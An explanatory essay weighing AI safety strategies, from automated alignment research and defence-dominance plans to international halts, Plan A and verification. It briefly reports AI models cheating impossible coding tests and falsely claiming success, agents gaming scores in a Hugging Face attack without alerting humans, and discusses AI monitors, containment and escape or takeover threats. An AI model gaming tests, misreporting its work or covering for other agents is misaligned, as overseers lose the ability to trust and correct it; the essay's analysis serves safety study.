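Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success, but others call for judgement. In alignment, these include deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one, and whether good behaviour in a test will continue when the system has real power. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and it took decisive experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Physicists could recover because their mistakes were survivable, but a mistake about whether a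 superintelligence is aligned may not be.

AI could make such errors harder to find. Developers train it partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. It may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Faced with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of cases. People can still catch most of these errors, but they may not be able to when the work is more advanced.

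Well-conducted studies can together support a wrong conclusion if they rely on the same false assumption. Ten papers might each support the claim that a new system is safe, and each have a 20 percent chance of being mistaken. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are mistaken is at least 10 percent. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice which assumptions they share.

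OpenAI's 2022 plan answered this by assuming that checking research is easier than doing it. The evidence for that is mixed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, automated reviews identified many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the serious ones were hard to find among minor complaints. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Zvi notes a finding that AI reviewers catch major errors in papers over 50 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for human reviewers. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but less with a false assumption that the reviewing AI shares.

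Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller, easier ones, or have two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues consider these methods promising but unfinished, because some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement and nobody has a good way to combine answers that depend on each other. They suggest testing the methods on finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned. If human reviewers with AI assistance kept accepting conclusions that later proved false, a developer would have good reason to postpone the handoff.

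### Faster alignment and even faster capabilities

The same AI may be better at making AI more capable. A capability researcher can run a test and see whether the score went up, whereas an alignment researcher often has to infer what a good score means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that rewarding AI for results a computer can verify may therefore produce better capability researchers than alignment researchers. Chen and colleagues add that some serious faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on those faults would take far longer than the 30-minute training runs in their study.

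In March 2022, before OpenAI adopted its plan, Leike recognised the problem that AI may already be automating the rest of machine learning research by the time it can contribute much to alignment. This is because most of the daily work in experimental alignment research resembles other machine learning research.

By the earlier arithmetic, this can mean that automation reduces how much alignment research the leader finishes before a rival catches up. If only 10 percent of the rival's capability research can't be automated, the rival works about seven times faster and closes a six-month gap in less than four weeks. In that time the leader, whose alignment research runs three times faster, does about two and a half months' worth. It would have done six months' worth if neither had automated anything.

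A rival six months behind would probably have a weaker AI and a smaller speed-up, so this example is pessimistic. The leader can also assign most of its AI systems to alignment and stop making them more capable. Any company can do this, but it gives up more the closer its rivals are.

### Wei Dai's worry about wisdom

The computer scientist Wei Dai worries that wisdom lags behind technology and that AI could widen the gap. Some questions about superintelligence are philosophical, such as what it should value or whose wishes it should follow when people disagree. Dai thinks people readily accept bad philosophical ideas but somehow make progress together over the long run. AI could supply persuasive arguments for bad ideas and disrupt the slow process by which people have corrected them. The claim that checking work is easier than producing it is also weakest in philosophy, where experiments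 can't reveal mistakes.

A supporter of automated research can reply that the first systems need only do what their developers intend, and that people could take up most of these philosophical questions later, in the stable period that MIRI's 2017 chain put before any decision about the far future. But automated research doesn't create a stable period. If it succeeds, developers can build more capable systems sooner, and Dai's questions become urgent unless someone holds development back.

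## Could safe AI systems protect the world from unsafe ones?

The owner of an aligned system could try to make other developers' mistakes less dangerous instead of stopping those developers. Aligned AI would repair weak software, watch for rogue systems, and do so much of the world's paid work that an unaligned system would struggle to earn money or acquire computing power. The danger would shrink as aligned systems came to outnumber and outmatch unaligned ones, with no single act ending the acute risk period. This is roughly what Christiano means by using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI might grow.

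### Magma and the agency

Karnofsky worked out a version of this strategy in 2022, in his story about Magma, the imaginary company six months to two years ahead of its rivals. He calls the method nearcasting, which means asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. Magma's partner is IAIA, an imaginary international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA might be a private nonprofit or have a treaty behind it. Its main strength is that governments usually follow its advice, because its staff are known to be experts.

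| Phase | What Magma does | What IAIA does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet has AI that is both very powerful and safe | Works mainly on alignment, tightens security, seeks deals or mergers with rivals, and shares evidence of danger | Monitors projects and presses careless developers, with closure as a last step if it has the legal power | Magma's AI could itself cause the catastrophe, so Magma can't yet use it against the risk from others |
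| Magma has such AI, but others may deploy unsafe systems | Sells or gives away AI that finds security flaws and detects rogue systems, and keeps improving it | Requires security repairs, and alignment as good as the best known methods achieve | Holding the safe system back now adds more risk than using it |
| Little risk of unaligned AI remains anywhere | Supports governments and uses of AI that leave people better off | Tries to broker a peaceful settlement between competing powers | The main danger now comes from people who use obedient AI to seize power |

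In the first phase, Magma's security has to prevent theft and stop its own unaligned systems from escaping. Magma can give everyone its evidence of danger, but it should give methods that make AI both safer and more capable only to careful developers. Rivals might cooperate more readily if they owned shares in Magma, since they would then profit from its success.

Most of the protection comes in the second phase. Karnofsky hopes that Magma will release safe systems before careless developers have comparable ones, and that customers will prefer them because they are safe. He hopes Magma will then use the money and the AI's help with research to build the next safe system first too. The careful company therefore has to keep racing. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for a developer also called Magma, recommends that it scale up its AI's capabilities aggressively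 until AI makes software research more than about three times faster. From outside, such a company would look much like a reckless one, which could make its rivals hurry too.

Safe AI systems might fail to protect the world if alignment methods stop working on more capable systems, or if careless developers invest more and pull ahead. Unsafe systems might also do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. IAIA would then urge governments to suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force. Karnofsky can even imagine Magma, as a last resort, deploying a system that might be catastrophically misaligned because somebody else is about to deploy a worse one.

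So the strategy has a rule for giving up on defence, but somebody must notice that defence is failing while governments can still act. Karnofsky also assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent, mean well and trust each other, which he admits is rosy. The lead he assumes for Magma is also optimistic, because the typical top model has recently kept its position for only seven weeks.

### How far must safe systems outnumber unsafe ones?

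The answer depends on the balance of attack and defence, meaning how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker with given resources. Suppose defenders need *k* units of computing power for every unit an attacker uses, and safe systems run on a share *s* of the world's computing power. Safe systems are then strong enough if

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) ≥ *k*

If safe systems have 90 percent of the computing power, they have nine units for each unit that unsafe systems have. That is plenty if *k* is 3, but if *k* is 20 they would need just over 95 percent. If *k* is 1,000 they would need 99.9 percent, and the only way to get there may be to find and stop almost every unsafe project, which would turn the strategy into a ban.

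Nobody knows *k* for AI, and it surely differs between kinds of attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares AI capable of taking over the world with equally capable AI that follows orders to prevent a takeover. It concludes that the balance is uncertain, so there may be an existential threat even if developers solve alignment.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, is more hopeful. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he models attack and defence as a game. A much more intelligent player can predict the opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. If intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have more computing power and use it wisely, many contests that now favour attackers could favour defenders instead.

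But a clever defender can still lose to a simple weapon. Herd points out that a huge explosion is fairly easy to set off, and almost nothing people build could survive a nuclear one. Barak's argument works best where defenders lose because they overlooked something, as they often do in computer security.

### Computer security and biology

Barak thinks computer security probably favours defence in the long run. Companies earn money from new features, but a security flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. If AI makes programming nearly free, companies no longer have to choose between features and repairs. AI could also help prove mathematically that important programs do what their specifications require. Much insecurity exists because hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks all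 night. AI agents could do that work cheaply. Barak expects attackers to have some success in the short run, because they may adopt AI sooner.

He is less sure about biology. An attacker needs materials and equipment as well as knowledge, and has to make and spread the weapon without anyone noticing. This helps explain why biological attacks are very rare while cyberattacks happen all the time. But many people may be able to get the materials, so they may now be stopped by a lack of knowledge that AI could provide.

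Defence against biological attack also requires physical work. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered, and people have to agree to take it. Governments could prepare by building systems that detect new viruses early, stocking better protective equipment, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if the AI threat turns out to be small.

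The difference affects how much a developer gains by withholding a dangerous capability. Barak expects open models to make dangerous biological advice available eventually, whatever the closed developers do, so he sees refusals by AI models as a way to delay this. Open models lag by a few months, which could be long enough to repair a popular web browser but is much less likely to be long enough to build vaccine factories.

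### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic began giving defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. About 50 organisations received it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic described the programme, Project Glasswing, as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders.

The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, because only a limited number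 of partners supplied data.

Anthropic has since replaced the programme with three tiers of access. Security teams and maintainers of open-source software can apply for the first, which covers work such as analysing malicious programs. The second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or those of its clients. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet the group's members together.

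Repairing flaws has gone much less well than finding them, though some partners did fix what they found. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as a similar scan with an older Claude model found in version 148. Mozilla employs engineers and controls its own product, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

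Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public record of its findings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 repairs by 9 November. The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs. It can't include every repair, since Mozilla alone made more than 217, but it suggests that open-source maintainers are falling far behind.

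Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Of the 442 Glasswing flaws with entries in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. That could mean defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that most of the flaws weren't worth attacking.

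The security expert Bruce Schneier was already sceptical in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it strange that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been repaired. He also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much safer the world's software has become.

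Glasswing didn't need AGI, so AI-assisted defence can begin with systems far less capable than the most capable ones that can be aligned. Anthropic can report a flaw, but it can't make a maintainer repair it or a hospital install the repair. Time is also limited because other models are catching up. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so if Mythos Preview was a typical leader, anyone could download a model with similar skills by about November 2026. If Mythos was further ahead than usual, defenders have longer. Either way, attackers will be able to exploit any flaw still unpatched when its lead ends, and they need to find only one that works.

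### If everyone has an obedient AGI

Patching software defends against weak or moderately capable attackers. *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* describes a scenario in which more and more people control obedient AGIs. This is harder to defend against because those AGIs can improve themselves without human help. Herd thinks the first aligned AGIs will take orders instead of acting on some broader idea of the good, because obedient AGIs are easier to build and the people in charge like power. He originally expected nobody to use an early AGI to stop all the others, since its owners might lack the nerve and a clumsy attempt could lead to nuclear war.

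Sooner or later, someone will order an AGI to hide and prepare an attack. It could build factories that copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons. Better computer security wouldn't help much, because the AGI would do most of this outside the systems defenders are watching. Decent people would hesitate to give such an order, so Herd fears that the worst of those able to attack would do so first.

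The risk of an attack rises with the number of AGI owners. If each owner has a 0.1 percent chance per year of ordering an attack, the risk with nine owners is about 0.9 percent a year. With ten thousand owners, an attack within the year is almost certain. The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why Herd worries more about AGI spreading without limit than about a few governments having it.

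One commenter replied that exponential growth helps defenders as much as attackers, so the side with more resources should stay ahead. Herd answered that the worst actor would be the first to grow as fast as possible, while others would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, into a weapons factory. If defenders start with 1,000 times the attacker's resources and double them every year, a hidden attacker that doubles its resources every six months needs about ten years to catch up, which gives defenders a long time to find it. An attacker that doubles its resources every month needs only about 11 months.

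So the argument depends heavily on how fast an AGI can grow in secret. Another commenter doubted that early AGI could do so at all, because it would need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to hide, or extremely precise manufacturing, which is difficult. Herd agreed that this would delay the danger until robots could do roughly what human workers do, but he expected such robots within ten years. Defenders could therefore keep track of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

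Advice from the AGIs might also help. A commenter argued that if a fight is likely to end in disaster and cooperation would leave most owners better off, every owner's AGI will tell them so. Herd was not sure that a stable form of cooperation exists for the AGIs to recommend. Even if it does, an owner who wants to rule the world can ignore the advice. Sharing the gains from AGI widely would give most people less reason to attack, but Herd noted that if AGI spreads far enough, some owners will be teenagers with irrational urges.

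A sharper objection was that Herd can't claim that the first attack wins and also deny that a pivotal act is feasible, because the same capabilities would let a well-meaning owner stop everyone else. Herd accepted this, and later wrote that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt such an act before AGI spread, even if it was risky. He now hopes that they will stop everyone from building by declaring a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. This replaces the strategy of protecting the world while everyone keeps building.

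### Barak's case for broad access

Herd's remedy leaves a small group in control of the most powerful technology in the world, which is one of the outcomes Barak most wants to avoid. He does not think a future controlled by AI or a few unelected people would be good, even if everybody were rich. He therefore distrusts proposals that reduce competition between AI companies or reserve the best systems for a select group. He accepts safety restrictions but wants them to address specific, measurable risks.

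Barak worries that AI could make it easier for a government to persecute its political opponents. A ruler who wants to do this today needs many officials to go along, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to journalists. AI systems might do none of these things. Courts and legislatures have also been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may be unable to check what the executive does. Barak doesn't want AI systems to become whistleblowers, partly because a system in a secret facility knows too little about the outside world to judge whether it is taking part in a seizure of power. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens so they can monitor the government.

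Restricted access could also end in the war that Herd fears. In one of Barak's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general use. The best systems then exist only inside AI companies and security agencies. China begins its own secret programme, each side hears rumours about the other's progress, and one strikes while it believes it has a temporary advantage. Very few actors own powerful AI in this scenario, whereas Herd's disaster begins with too many, so limiting the number of owners doesn't remove the temptation to strike first.

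Barak believes that companies can offer even dangerous models widely if they monitor how people use them. A North Korean intelligence officer might try harmful requests on a model that merely refuses them, but he would be more cautious if the attempt could expose his whole plan. The monitors would themselves be AI. Barak thinks this can work because current models mostly fail by pursuing their assigned task in the wrong way, and don't secretly share some other goal. A model assigned to catch misbehaviour should therefore not conspire with the model it monitors.

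The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this description, since the agents were trying to get a better score on their assigned problems. Investigators found no agent that alerted a human, which gives some reason to doubt that AI systems will report each other. But nobody had assigned those agents to act as monitors, so the case is not a direct test of Barak's proposal. A company could test it directly by placing monitors among agents that have a strong incentive to cheat and counting how often the monitors report cheating.

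Barak and Herd are partly talking about different kinds of access. Barak's main example is ChatGPT, which nearly a billion people use without possessing the model, so OpenAI can watch for abuse and cut people off. Herd worries about people who control an AGI completely and can order it to do anything. Many people could have the first kind of access while only a few had the second. A commenter on Herd's essay proposed much the same arrangement, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The companies that run the models would still have great power, which is why Barak also wants competition and outside oversight.

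The arrangement lasts only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Defences must be ready by then, or somebody has to prevent the release. The slow repairs under Glasswing suggest that a few months' head start is not enough to prepare the defences, and no company has the authority to prevent the release.

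## Could governments stop or slow development for long enough?

Unlike companies, governments can forbid the release of a dangerous model and send inspectors into a data centre against its owner's wishes. But they may agree on a treaty too late, or the treaty may collapse before anyone has solved alignment.

### How MIRI came to favour a halt

In 2017, MIRI hoped for a minimal aligned AGI whose developers understood how each part worked. By 2025, MIRI thought the field was on course to build superintelligence with "little to no understanding" of how its systems function and no robust way to control them. It still wanted a stable period for unhurried alignment work, but now wanted governments to create it by stopping development.

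Barnett and Scher (2025) set out this position for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The last four columns of the table give the team's risk ratings for each response. "Lock-in" means that a bad regime becomes permanent.

| Scenario | How it might prevent a catastrophe | How it is most likely to fail | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
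|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, then stop it worldwide | Countries don't agree, or they stop and have no plan for what comes next | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of AI development everywhere | The race provokes rivals, or the US builds a system it can't control | High | Low | High | High |
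| Light-Touch | Companies develop AI with little regulation, and investment in defence protects the public | Companies race, and dangerous models spread to anyone who wants them | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck advanced projects | Countries lose sight of each other's projects, or an act of sabotage starts a war | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

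MIRI prefers an Off Switch and Halt. The Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions that would let humanity stop AI development on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems until researchers could justify resuming, which MIRI thinks might take decades.

Separating the Off Switch from the Halt makes the proposal easier to accept. A government that sees no need for a moratorium may still want to be able to impose one, and the monitoring required for an Off Switch would also help it against terrorists. But an Off Switch protects nobody unless governments use it in time. They would have to agree beforehand on what evidence would trigger a Halt, or they would argue about it while the danger grew.

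The low ratings in the first row also apply only to a Halt that works. If countries tried and failed to agree on one, the world would be in a situation described by one of the other rows, perhaps after losing several years.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to halt development in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if it were in force today, but that new capabilities or methods could weaken it, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. In the 2025 version, they conceded that the treaty would mean giving up America's technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear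 costs.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which things go well. It lays out Plan A, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. (Greenblatt's plans A to E, from 2025, are a different set.)

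Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

1. In the late 2020s several alarming advances convince the US government that it has lost control of AI development. It fears that China will overtake it if it slows down alone, so it proposes joint regulation, and China agrees.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. New training stops in the meantime.
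3. In the early 2030s companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek resume training in these data centres. A ceiling limits how capable their systems may be, and both countries raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses. Billions of copies work on alignment and on most other problems.
5. Around 2040, when people are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Humans still make everyday policy.

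In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the last step. Alexander says the short gap is for the sake of the story, and that if the aligned systems wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

Plan A slows AI development only relative to the pace its authors otherwise expect. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes one of them, Thomas Larsen, who wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies keep selling AI throughout. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. The government supports everyone else with a dividend, which in Alexander's account rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi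 finds the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth.

The plan also requires "Total Research Transparency". According to the unofficial *Executive summary*, companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, so that everyone can see what the others are building. They keep the weights secret, partly because a secret project could use a capable open-weight model to build its successor. On the authors' default trajectory, AI goes from outperforming the top human experts to superintelligence in only two months.

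During the pause in the mid-2030s, safety depends mainly on containing the AI systems. Each data centre's connection to the outside is so slow that copying a model's weights over it would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

Plan A is therefore partly a version of automated alignment research, with about ten years instead of a company's seven-week lead. But the extra time does not remove the risk that researchers will come to believe a false theory. Soares, whom Zvi quotes, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written because he expects people who work with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He hopes an attempt would at least produce evidence frightening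 enough to make governments shut everything down. *Executive summary* reports that the authors themselves worry most about a harmful design getting through all the safeguards.

### Would China and the United States agree?

Plan A assumes that the US acts wisely and everyone else acts as they realistically would. China might accept a deal because it shares some of the fears about AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The second reason would disappear if China caught up, so the deal is easiest to make while the US leads, although that is also when Americans have the most to lose by making it.

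The leading American companies would probably resist too. *AI 2040* expects them to find arguments for whatever strategy lets them keep accumulating power. One commenter on *AI 2040* thought the companies had more to fear from their own government. If presidential candidates compete to look tough on AI, a simple promise to take over the companies may appeal to voters more than a complicated treaty, and a government that believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. A takeover would not necessarily rule out a deal with China, but it would give the US the means for the National Project that MIRI considers so dangerous.

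Zvi tells people who say neither country would ever agree that they should get to work on an alternative. That is a fair reply to critics who share his view of the danger. Others, such as the journalist Timothy B. Lee, find the scenario implausible because they don't think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi agrees that anyone who expects superintelligence to be far off should oppose Plan A.

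The plan may be useful even if governments adopt only part of it. Greenblatt thinks verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves, and that a poor version of the plan could develop into a better one.

### Why not stop completely?

The AI Futures Project calls a complete shutdown Plan S. It takes the idea seriously but expects even a well-implemented version to collapse into another dangerous race, plausibly within a decade or so. Alexander cites the record of arms control, where the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

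Suppose an AI treaty has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year. It has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. If alignment takes ten years, the treaty is a reasonable bet. If it takes 25, the treaty will probably fail first, and it would have been better to use the early years for research on capable systems, if that research is safe.

Most of the disagreement is about that proviso. The authors say that people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable, or if more capable AI early in the deal would add more danger than help. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about alignment has good reason to choose Plan S even if the treaty is likely to fail, since the advanced AIs themselves might cause the catastrophe. The authors also think the best version of Plan S would openly treat the pause as temporary and use several years of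 it to plan how to resume development.

People also disagree about how to use a longer pause. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to use it to make humans more intelligent, because alignment may be as far beyond present understanding as a Moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. A co-author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence that much was very unlikely even within 60 years, and that some enhanced people might just build superintelligence faster. If he is right about the 60 years, researchers much like today's would have to do the work during a pause of 20 or 30 years.

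Plan A might last longer than a ban because it gives every country a share of the new wealth, which each would lose by leaving. But a country that cheated would also have far more to gain, because it would have much better technology to misuse. Two rival governments would also have to agree every time they raised the ceiling. If China thought a system was safe and the US didn't, one of them would have to give way or the deal would stall.

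### What inspectors would have to find

Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and find undeclared ones. Finding undeclared sites is harder, because a country that hides a site will not help inspectors find it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspections that could begin immediately at declared sites. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Chips could later report their own locations. To check how the chips are used, inspectors would need equipment that can recognise a forbidden training run without exposing companies' secrets. Alexander says the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to develop. If a crisis persuaded governments to act in 2029, and superintelligence was due in 2030, they would want to have started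 that work well before the crisis.

Large undeclared sites are fairly easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city and their buildings are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one method among several. Small sites are harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps data centres from public records and satellite images. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites that no news report or database mentions, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a site of 100 megawatts holds about 67,000 chips. Inspectors would do better than Epoch AI if they had chip makers' sales records, which an outside group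 lacks.

Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could secretly keep between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began hiding chips a year before the deal and the US carried out the plan competently. One commenter put the median secret project at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, though an author replied that this figure didn't allow for detection. Even a small share may therefore be a lot of chips. For comparison, MIRI's 2025 agenda says that the most advanced training needed "many thousands".

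However, the legal projects would have about 66 times as much computing power as a secret project with 1.5 percent of the total. The AI Futures Project calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to produce an explosion in AI capabilities. This estimate comes from a model, and the group says its members had different intuitions about it. It also assumes that the deal begins early enough. If AI is already speeding up AI research when the chips disappear, a secret project would need much less time.

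Research on better algorithms is harder still to detect. A few dozen people with a modest cluster can test ideas in an ordinary office, and anyone who remembers a new training method can take it to another country.

### How better algorithms use up the time

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable systems with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous training run needs *N* chips today, inspectors can miss a site with up to *d* chips, and better methods halve the number needed every *h* years. The limit then lasts

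*h* × log₂(*N* ÷ *d*) years

The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips, and varies the other two invented numbers.

| Time in which methods halve the chips needed | Inspectors can miss 10,000 chips | Inspectors can miss 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

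In the table, halving the pace of algorithmic research gains as much time as making inspectors ten times better at finding small sites. No combination in the table gains the several decades that MIRI thinks a Halt might need. Gaining that much time would require both very good inspectors and a near stop to research, which is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

The halving time is uncertain, and past progress may be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* said that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a ban on large experiments would also slow the discovery of better methods. Even then, a single breakthrough could suddenly make a limit useless, and a smooth halving time doesn't account for that.

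Plan A aims to slow progress in algorithms while letting legal computing power grow. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that better algorithms would spread to secret projects and help them too. Chips built under inspection would stay out of those projects, so if the world built ten times as many, a secret project's share of computing power would fall to a tenth of what it was.

One commenter objected that Plan A can't hold algorithms back while requiring companies to publish them. He argued that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, as Google's did when they published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He proposed requiring researchers to get security clearances, making it a serious crime to spread advanced methods, and placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

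An author answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another participant asked what would happen when this system discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it without the other knowing. The critic agreed that this would be very bad. He put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even then, and valued secrecy only for the delay.

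Secrecy may gain some years, but it makes the treaty less stable at the end. Openness lets each side see what the other knows, but it also gives every secret project the same ideas. An alternative that one participant called "Plan A*" avoids part of this dilemma by letting algorithms improve while severely restricting the supply of chips. He thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the plan's authors counted it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

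### Dry tinder

Plan A's growing supply of chips would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, a problem Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". Governments would have spent years building enormous data centres while holding back the research that could use them to build superintelligence. If the deal ended, both sides could immediately switch the chips to that research.

One proposed answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's chips, so China would destroy them first, and the US would do the same to its chips in Mongolia. According to *Executive summary*, Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable.

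The destruction looks like the weakest of these. A government that thought it could hold its sites for a few more weeks might keep the chips running, and those weeks might be decisive. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi quotes, couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially since Canada is easy for the US to attack. Zvi didn't think this was an especially hard part of the plan if Canada was paid enough. A treaty that restricts chips, such as Plan A*, leaves less to destroy.

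### Holding rivals back by threatening sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which needs much less agreement. If one country came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing the data centre. This threat is meant to deter every country from trying to get that far ahead. Countries could make the arrangement safer by telling each other which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres far from cities. They would also track advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

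A country could adopt MAIM by itself, without a treaty or trust. It could also start sooner than Plan A, because spies and hackers already exist. But MAIM works only if rivals can detect an advanced project and sabotage it. MIRI thinks both are probably possible while training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. Better algorithms would weaken MAIM by reducing the number of chips needed, just as they would weaken a treaty.

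Countries must also know when to act. The use of a nuclear weapon is obvious, but AI systems gain capability gradually and mostly out of sight. If a government waits too long, it loses to its rival, but if it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that was never a threat. Under a treaty, it could first send inspectors to check whether the project is a threat. MIRI rates the risk of war as high under MAIM and low under a Halt, although a Halt would eventually need some threat of force against countries that ignored it.

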